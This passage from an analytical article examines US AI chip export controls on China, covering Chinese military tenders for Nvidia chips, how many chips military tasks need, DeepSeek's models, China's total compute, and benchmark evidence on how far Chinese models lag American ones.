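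Some of the records suggest the controls slowed purchases. After the 2022 and 2023 rules, the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which the United States blacklisted for developing military supercomputers, failed to complete some tenders for American technology and had to readvertise them. Costello thinks the military took about a year to adapt. In 2024 Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at NUDT, told Reuters that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

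### Would the army rely on American chips?

Jensen Huang has argued that the Chinese army "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, says that military use of restricted chips would be "a nonstarter, without support, software, or maintenance", and that China has enough chips of its own for its armed forces, "with millions to spare".

There is some evidence that the Chinese military is turning to domestic hardware. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that many of the tenders they reviewed require domestic technology. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, studied several hundred tenders from 2025 and concluded that the army was making more use of contractors who claim to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters couldn't confirm this, but it did find demand for Huawei chips among military-linked bodies. Huawei can't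 meet civilian demand, so China hardly has millions of AI chips to spare, but Beijing could give the army priority.

On the other hand, the institutions whose academics cited the A100 in 35 patent applications cited Huawei's Ascend chips in only 15. Researchers have reasons to prefer Nvidia even if their government doesn't. Their existing code probably runs on Nvidia's chips, and an A100 keeps working after Nvidia withdraws support.

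Huang's argument is therefore more convincing for deployed weapons than for research. It would be reckless to build a missile force around chips whose supply a foreign government could cut off. A researcher who needs results this year risks much less by using eight of those chips, and the results can help design a weapon that contains no American parts.

### How many chips does a military project need?

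Nvidia also argues that the quantities are too small to matter. In Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs*, a spokesperson called it "silly" to think that China's military would rely on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more. Training or serving a leading model can take that many chips, but most of the tasks in the tenders need fewer.

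Three army requests were for at least eight H20s to run DeepSeek's R1 model, according to Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*. R1's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and eight H20s have 768 gigabytes of memory, so a single eight-chip server can hold the whole model. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, says an eight-chip H200 server is also enough to adapt a leading Chinese model for cyber operations or autonomous weapons development.

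Password cracking doesn't need a large cluster either. In January 2024, a Cyberspace Force unit sought four A100 servers that could run hashcat, a program that guesses passwords at high speed. Each guess is independent, so the chips don't need fast connections to each other, and every extra chip shortens the search.

Smugglers can easily supply such quantities. The PLA laboratory wanted 16 H100s, about one for every 18,000 chips smuggled into China through 2025, even by Epoch AI's low estimate. In the largest contract WireScreen found, NUDT ordered a cluster of 474 servers for 396 million yuan ($55 million). If each server had held eight H100s, the cluster would have had about 3,800 chips, just over 1 percent of the same estimate. But the price, about $116,000 a server, suggests fewer or older chips.

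The Chinese military can also rent AI chips. Its Joint Logistics Support Force agreed to buy up to 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) of GPU time from Paratera, a listed Chinese company. Assuming a price of $2 an hour per chip, that would pay for about 160 chips running continuously for a year. US licences for H200s forbid remote use by the military, but a data centre using smuggled chips has no licence that could be revoked for allowing it.

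What the controls can achieve depends on the task:

| Military use | Rough number of chips | Likely effect of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding a drone or robot | One small processor | Very little |
| Running or adapting an existing model | 8 to 16 | Some delay and a higher price |
| Large simulations | Hundreds to thousands | Higher costs and smaller clusters |
| AI services for many users | Thousands or more | Fewer users, unless Chinese chips fill the gap |
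| Training a leading model | Tens of thousands | The largest effect, but mainly on civilian developers |

Entry 3A090 does not cover most of the chips inside weapons. Neowin reports that the Chinese army wanted an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for robots, to put in a 33-pound robotic dog. Battery-powered processors usually score well below the limits for data-centre chips, although selling one to a military unit can still require a licence under other rules.

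It is harder to judge whether the controls hinder military simulations. The New York Times reported that units working on simulations of nuclear explosions were among those seeking American chips. A large simulation can use more chips than a smuggler could discreetly deliver at once. But China has other ways to run simulations. Its Sunway TaihuLight, built with Chinese processors, was the world's fastest supercomputer in 2016.

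### DeepSeek and the armed forces

The Chinese military doesn't have to train a leading model itself, because it can use one from a civilian company. McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial developers, rather than the government, build China's most capable models. They argue that slowing those developers will therefore hold back the military too.

Reuters found a dozen Chinese army tenders from 2025 that involved DeepSeek's models and one that involved Alibaba's Qwen. One unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, flight-path analysis and comparing images, and another wanted to use DeepSeek to command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack". The state arms maker Norinco has unveiled a military vehicle that it says uses DeepSeek to drive itself. Reuters couldn't establish whether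 all the products in the documents it reviewed had been built.

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, puts part of the blame on Nvidia. In a January letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), he told the commerce secretary that Nvidia engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently on H800s. Nvidia's records described "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", which means fitting the training method to the chip. On an H800, that would include reducing the traffic over its slow connections. Nvidia had also proposed packaging DeepSeek's model as a ready-made product for Nvidia's business customers.

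Moolenaar conceded that DeepSeek looked like a civilian laboratory at the time and wasn't on any American blacklist. But he argued that if Nvidia couldn't foresee the military use of DeepSeek's models, it can't reliably certify that H200s sold to Chinese companies won't serve the army. Nvidia replied that it would be nonsensical for China's military to depend on American technology, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia says Chinese military dependence on American tech would be nonsensical*. That doesn't address his point about certification, because the army can benefit from a model trained on Nvidia chips without owning the chips.

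A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, which goes further than Moolenaar's evidence about Nvidia. The tenders alone can't establish this, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and an army unit or its contractor can download them without the company's help or knowledge. DeepSeek and China's defence ministry didn't respond to Reuters' questions about military use. When Bloomberg asked about the universities seeking H200s, the Chinese embassy in Washington said that Beijing opposed the "weaponisation" of technological and economic issues, but didn't say what the chips were for.

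Open-weight models also limit what the controls can achieve. Once a Chinese developer has published a model's weights, the military can run it on a single server, and later export rules can't change that. The military could also download an open American model, though it might not trust one. Chip controls can still deny the military the models that Chinese companies would have trained with more computing power, but this matters only if those models would have been better than the ones anyone can already download.

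## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Chinese developers almost certainly have far less computing power than they would have bought in an open market. It is harder to show how much this has held back their models. In most tests during 2026, the best Chinese models performed about as well as American models released four to eight months earlier, a shorter lag than the chip shortage would suggest.

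### How much computing power China has

Nobody publishes a total, but one can piece together a rough one from the estimates for bought, smuggled and Chinese-made chips:

| Supply | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips in China at the end of 2025 | About 2 million | Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips were a third of the total |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | Epoch AI's forecast |
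| Other Chinese designers' output in 2026 | About 540,000 | Morgan Stanley's market shares, treated as shares of computing power |
| Licensed Nvidia sales, August to October 2026 | 65,000 to 100,000 | Nvidia's revenue and likely prices |
| Total by the end of 2026 | About 3.5 million | Leaves out chips smuggled during 2026 |

Nvidia makes that much computing power in about eight weeks. The total for 2025 could be anywhere from 1.6 million to 2.9 million, depending on how much smuggling there was. Even if Chinese companies also rented two million H100s, the most that Malaysia's planned data centres could power, they would have less than a quarter of the computing power Nvidia makes in 2026.

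Chinese companies plainly wanted more chips than they got, so low demand doesn't explain the small total. Sellers applied to export 3.4 million chips to China in six months. Huang's estimate of the market implies that China would take 11 percent of Nvidia's output. That would be 2.5 million H100-equivalents in 2026, far more than all of China's chip designers will make this year. But since December 2025, Beijing has caused part of the shortage by keeping out H200s that Washington had licensed.

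The controls also made the chips China did import less useful. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) of Epoch AI estimate that about a million Nvidia GPUs reached China legally in 2024, mostly cut-down models such as the H20. A million H20s have the arithmetic capacity of only about 150,000 H100s.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls should be judged by the gap in computing power between the United States and China, since American policy also tries to widen that gap by building more at home. The controls have done well by that measure, but part of the gap comes from American spending and would exist without them.

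### DeepSeek V3 and its $5.6 million

Critics of the controls most often cite DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek wrote in its technical report that it trained the model on 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.79 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), or just under two months.

DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion of them for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active weight per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A model of the same size that used all its weights for every token would have needed 18 times as many.

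DeepSeek calculated a training cost of $5.6 million by assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) recounts how this figure, for a model comparable to GPT-4, helped send technology shares down and started a debate over whether the controls had backfired. But the figure covers only the final training run, not earlier research, failed experiments, salaries or data, as DeepSeek's report partly acknowledges. It also leaves out the cost of buying the chips, which would be about $61 million for 2,048 of them at $30,000 each.

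Accounts differ on which chips DeepSeek had. An American official told Reuters in 2025 that the company had obtained large numbers of H100s despite the ban, while Nvidia said its review indicated that DeepSeek had lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek wouldn't have needed banned chips for the training run it described, because the H800 was legal to export to China until October 2023. RAND counts the H800's legality as a failure of the early rules.

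### What the later models used

Epoch AI publishes estimates of the computation used to train many models and their scores on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests on one scale. It labels the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

| Model | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
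| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.8 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a quarter of the computation OpenAI had used for GPT-4 almost three years earlier, and an eleventh of what went into GPT-5. It still scored within two points of GPT-5, less than six months after GPT-5 came out.

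Training runs for these open Chinese models also grew slowly. Kimi K2.5 used less than twice as much computation as DeepSeek V3, released 13 months earlier. Over the same period, the largest runs worldwide would have more than quadrupled on McGuire's trend. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max may be an exception, at roughly 15 × 10²⁴ operations. A shortage of chips would explain the slow growth, but developers might instead have chosen to use their chips for experiments and serving users.

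China's chips are also divided among many developers. Blablová and Rahman calculate that the 400,000 Ascends Huawei hoped to make in 2025 could perform about 10²⁸ operations a year, in theory enough for twenty training runs the size of Grok 4's. In practice, dozens of developers share the chips, use many of them to run finished models, and get well below peak speed from large clusters. Several of these developers have held the lead among Chinese models. In November 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet, and by the following April DeepSeek had overtaken it.

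### How far behind the models are

CAISI tests models for the Commerce Department. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro nine sets of tasks in mathematics, science, software engineering, abstract reasoning and cybersecurity. It then used a method from educational testing that treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The method finds the ability scores and difficulty ratings that best fit all the results.

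GPT-5.5, the newest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own tests suggested a lag of only about two months. The two sets of results differ mainly because they come from different tasks. On a maths contest, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A developer can tune its model for a public test, deliberately or not, but has less chance to do so for a private one.

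CAISI might understate Chinese progress because it belongs to the same department as BIS, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and has reported shorter lags for other models. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), performed as well overall as an American model six months older, and as well on cyber tasks as one four months older.

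Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently reached a similar result. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on 70 short cyber tasks and one almost seven months old on simulated attacks against whole networks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models. It warned that Chinese models might not repeat the large jump in cyber skills that the newest American models made in April.

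Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, trailed the strongest American models at exploiting browser flaws. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws into working attacks. The strongest American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 still did better than GLM-5.2 on the same tests.

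In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with its earlier estimate of three months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Epoch AI also put the average gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the lag looks twice as long when measured by OpenAI's progress.

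*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind on another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, lags by six to seven months on cyber tasks.

| Evaluator | Date | Model | Lag in months | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | Five subjects, including private tests |
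| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 | Many tests combined |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | Artificial Analysis's index |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 | Overall ability |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 | Cyber tasks |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Cyber tasks |

A model's ranking can change a lot within weeks. Kimi K3 was third on Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A Chinese model looks closest to the frontier on the day it comes out, especially if American companies are about to release new models.

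Percentage leads can also mislead. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at a record low of 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) explains that this figure compares two scores on one test, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash got 81.1 and Anthropic's best model got 83.4. When scores are that high, a model can lead by only a few points, however much better it is at harder work. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

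Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that Americans keep hearing that China is catching up even though evaluations over the past year have consistently put it behind. She thinks people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and treat single examples as representative. The evidence supports her claim that China is behind, but it doesn't show the gap steadily growing.

### The lag one would expect

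Suppose that the compute used in the largest American training runs grows fivefold each year and that Chinese developers always have a tenth as much. They will reach today's American level once the Americans' compute has grown tenfold. If L is that time in years, then:

5^L = 10, so L = log 10 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.4 years

The deficit between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 corresponds to a lag of about 17 months, or 19 months with McGuire's slower growth rate of 4.2 times a year. A lag of only four to eight months would correspond to a much smaller deficit of between 1.7 and 2.9 times.

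This calculation leaves out improvements in training methods. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. If Chinese developers adopt better methods as quickly as American ones, both sides' effective compute grows 15-fold a year (5 × 3), and a tenfold deficit takes about ten months to make up.

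Shared progress in methods could explain much, but not all, of the difference between the expected lag and the measured one. The lag should grow if Chinese training runs expand more slowly than American ones. If Chinese runs grew only 1.8-fold in a year, for example, the deficit would widen from tenfold to 28-fold, and the lag from ten months to about fifteen. The measured lags hadn't grown like that by mid-2026.

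### Why the measured lag is shorter

Chinese companies could still draw on old stock, such as H800s bought before October 2023. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that these stockpiles matter less as training runs grow. It estimates that matching a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s would take about 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, with higher energy use and harder engineering. On this view, the controls may have their largest effects after 2026.

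Chinese developers may also have learned from American models through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The copier pays only to collect the stronger model's answers and train on them, because that model's owner has already paid for the trial and error behind them. The Korea Times reports that on September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of doing this aggressively and maliciously. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

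The technology site The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at exploiting software flaws. That is plausible, since American companies try to stop their public models from writing attacks, which leaves fewer good answers to copy. But the model would show the same pattern if its developer had neglected cyber tasks.

If much of China's progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, chip controls alone can't keep the gap wide. A developer that trains this way will stay fairly close behind the leader as long as it can get the leading model's answers. Overtaking the leader is harder, because training on those answers can't easily give a model skills that the leading model lacks.

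Finally, the amount of compute used in a training run doesn't predict a model's quality very well. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used over seven times as much to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet GPT-5 scored higher. Data, experiments and the skill of a developer's staff evidently matter a great deal, so a Chinese company with good researchers can make up for some of its missing chips. But the estimates are rough, and neither company faced export controls or lacked compute, so the comparison doesn't show what happens to a company with very little.

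### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limited Chinese companies' compute but argues that they didn't stop DeepSeek, which relied on better memory management and synthetic data instead. Some critics claim that the controls even made Chinese AI stronger, because the shortage of compute led companies to use it more efficiently.

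DeepSeek's engineers had to work around the H800's slow links. They set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle traffic between chips, and they limited how many servers each token's data could visit. With H100s, whose links are faster, they would have had less need for some of this work and could have used more of each chip for calculation.

V3's overall efficiency is less surprising than it seemed at the time. DeepSeek trained it with about a sixth of the compute used for GPT-4, 21 months after GPT-4 came out. At the usual pace of improvement in training methods, one would expect a saving of about that size with or without a chip shortage.

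A fairer test is to compare models trained with similar amounts of compute at the same time. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b were released within two weeks of each other, and each took nearly 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Qwen3 scored 145.8 on Epoch AI's index and gpt-oss scored 140.8. That favours the efficiency argument, though the margins of error overlap and OpenAI had a commercial reason not to give away its best work.

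Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied research and software across China in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers focused more on methods that save compute, such as compressing models and adjusting only a few of their weights. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese developers also copied language-model code to build on it more often, with an average increase of 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 among Americans.

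Jin and colleagues claim only an association. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 rule, which drew developers everywhere to language models. Chinese companies also had less money than the American leaders and would have wanted cheaper methods anyway. American developers have cut costs too, without a comparable chip shortage. Jin and colleagues cite Stanford's finding that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in about two years.

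The low prices of Chinese models are also weaker evidence of efficiency than they seem. On cyber tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But when CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, V4 ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. Prices also depend on the profit a company wants to make, so they don't directly measure how much computing it used.

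Scarcity probably pushed Chinese engineers to save compute, but it didn't necessarily leave them better off. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can use them on many more chips. DeepSeek could also have trained larger models with the same methods if it had had more chips.

### What Chinese developers say

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. This evidence is unusually specific because it links the compute shortage to a weakness that outsiders can test.

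At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting customers' demands used most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote much more to research. The shortage may therefore affect a Chinese company's current model less than it limits the experiments the company can run for its next one.

Shortages have sometimes affected customers. In February 2025, after R1 became popular, DeepSeek stopped letting customers add money to their accounts for nearly three weeks because it lacked server capacity. That alone isn't strong evidence about the controls, because OpenAI also paused new subscriptions in November 2023 when it couldn't meet demand, even though no export control applied to it.

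The newest evidence concerns rented chips. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). Bloomberg reported at the same time that data centres elsewhere in Asia had spare capacity. Together, the reports suggest that the new limits on renting had quickly cut Chinese developers off from chips they would otherwise have used.

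Tom's Hardware gives a projection that the lag could grow to nine months, from the three to six that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated in September. American companies were also tightening their defences against distillation at the time, so even if the lag grows, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

Developers have reasons to exaggerate a chip shortage. Claiming one gives them an excuse for a disappointing model and may help persuade officials in Beijing to allow more H200 imports. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence describes a "brutal price war" among Chinese AI companies, which suggests that not all of them are badly short of capacity to serve users. They may, however, be accepting losses to win customers, and a company can have enough chips to run a chatbot but too few to train its successor.

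### What would have happened without the controls?

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. Comparing China's lag before and after October 2022 is a poor substitute, because the industry changed when ChatGPT came out. There is also no other country with similar researchers, companies and market that could buy chips freely.

A lack of money would have limited some Chinese developers even without the controls. CAISI reports that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025. Even if it had spent all of that on B300s at $40,000 each, it could have bought only about 2,600, while American rivals were installing chips by the hundred thousand. Money is less of an obstacle for Z.ai now that it has listed its shares and its market value has risen to about $65 billion. Large companies such as ByteDance could always afford more chips than they were allowed to buy.

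The earlier calculation gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose Chinese developers would have had twice as much training compute without the controls. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, they would have been about three months further ahead, or about five months further ahead with three times as much. On those assumptions, the controls could account for much of a lag of four to eight months.

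These figures depend on assumptions that nobody can check. Chinese developers might have used extra chips poorly or mainly to serve customers. They might also have put less effort into saving compute, which would reduce the benefit. But more chips would have let them run more experiments and might have improved their methods, which the calculation treats as the same on both sides.

The controls allowed sales of the H800 for their first year, and smuggling and renting chips weakened them after that. A lag measured in 2026 arose under these weakened controls, so it can't show how much stricter ones would have slowed China.

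### What test scores leave out

A test score measures what one copy of a model can do, but not how many copies its owner can run. RAND argues that the United States' main advantage is the number of copies it can run, because a country with ten times the compute could run ten times as many AI workers. So two countries with equally good models could get very different amounts of research, software and military analysis from them.

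Evaluators usually remove the advantage of having more chips by giving each model the same computing budget. In AISI's simulated network attack, every model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most reliable American model succeeded in seven. If each new attempt had the same one-in-ten chance, an attacker who made ten attempts with Kimi K3 would succeed at least once about 65 percent of the time. More chips can therefore make up for a weaker model on some tasks, but Chinese developers have fewer of them.

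Scores also don't measure the experiments a developer is running for its next model. A developer with many users and few chips has to choose between serving those users and doing research. If it puts research first, its models may keep pace while its customers wait or go elsewhere. Cutting research to serve customers would not hurt its scores for some months.
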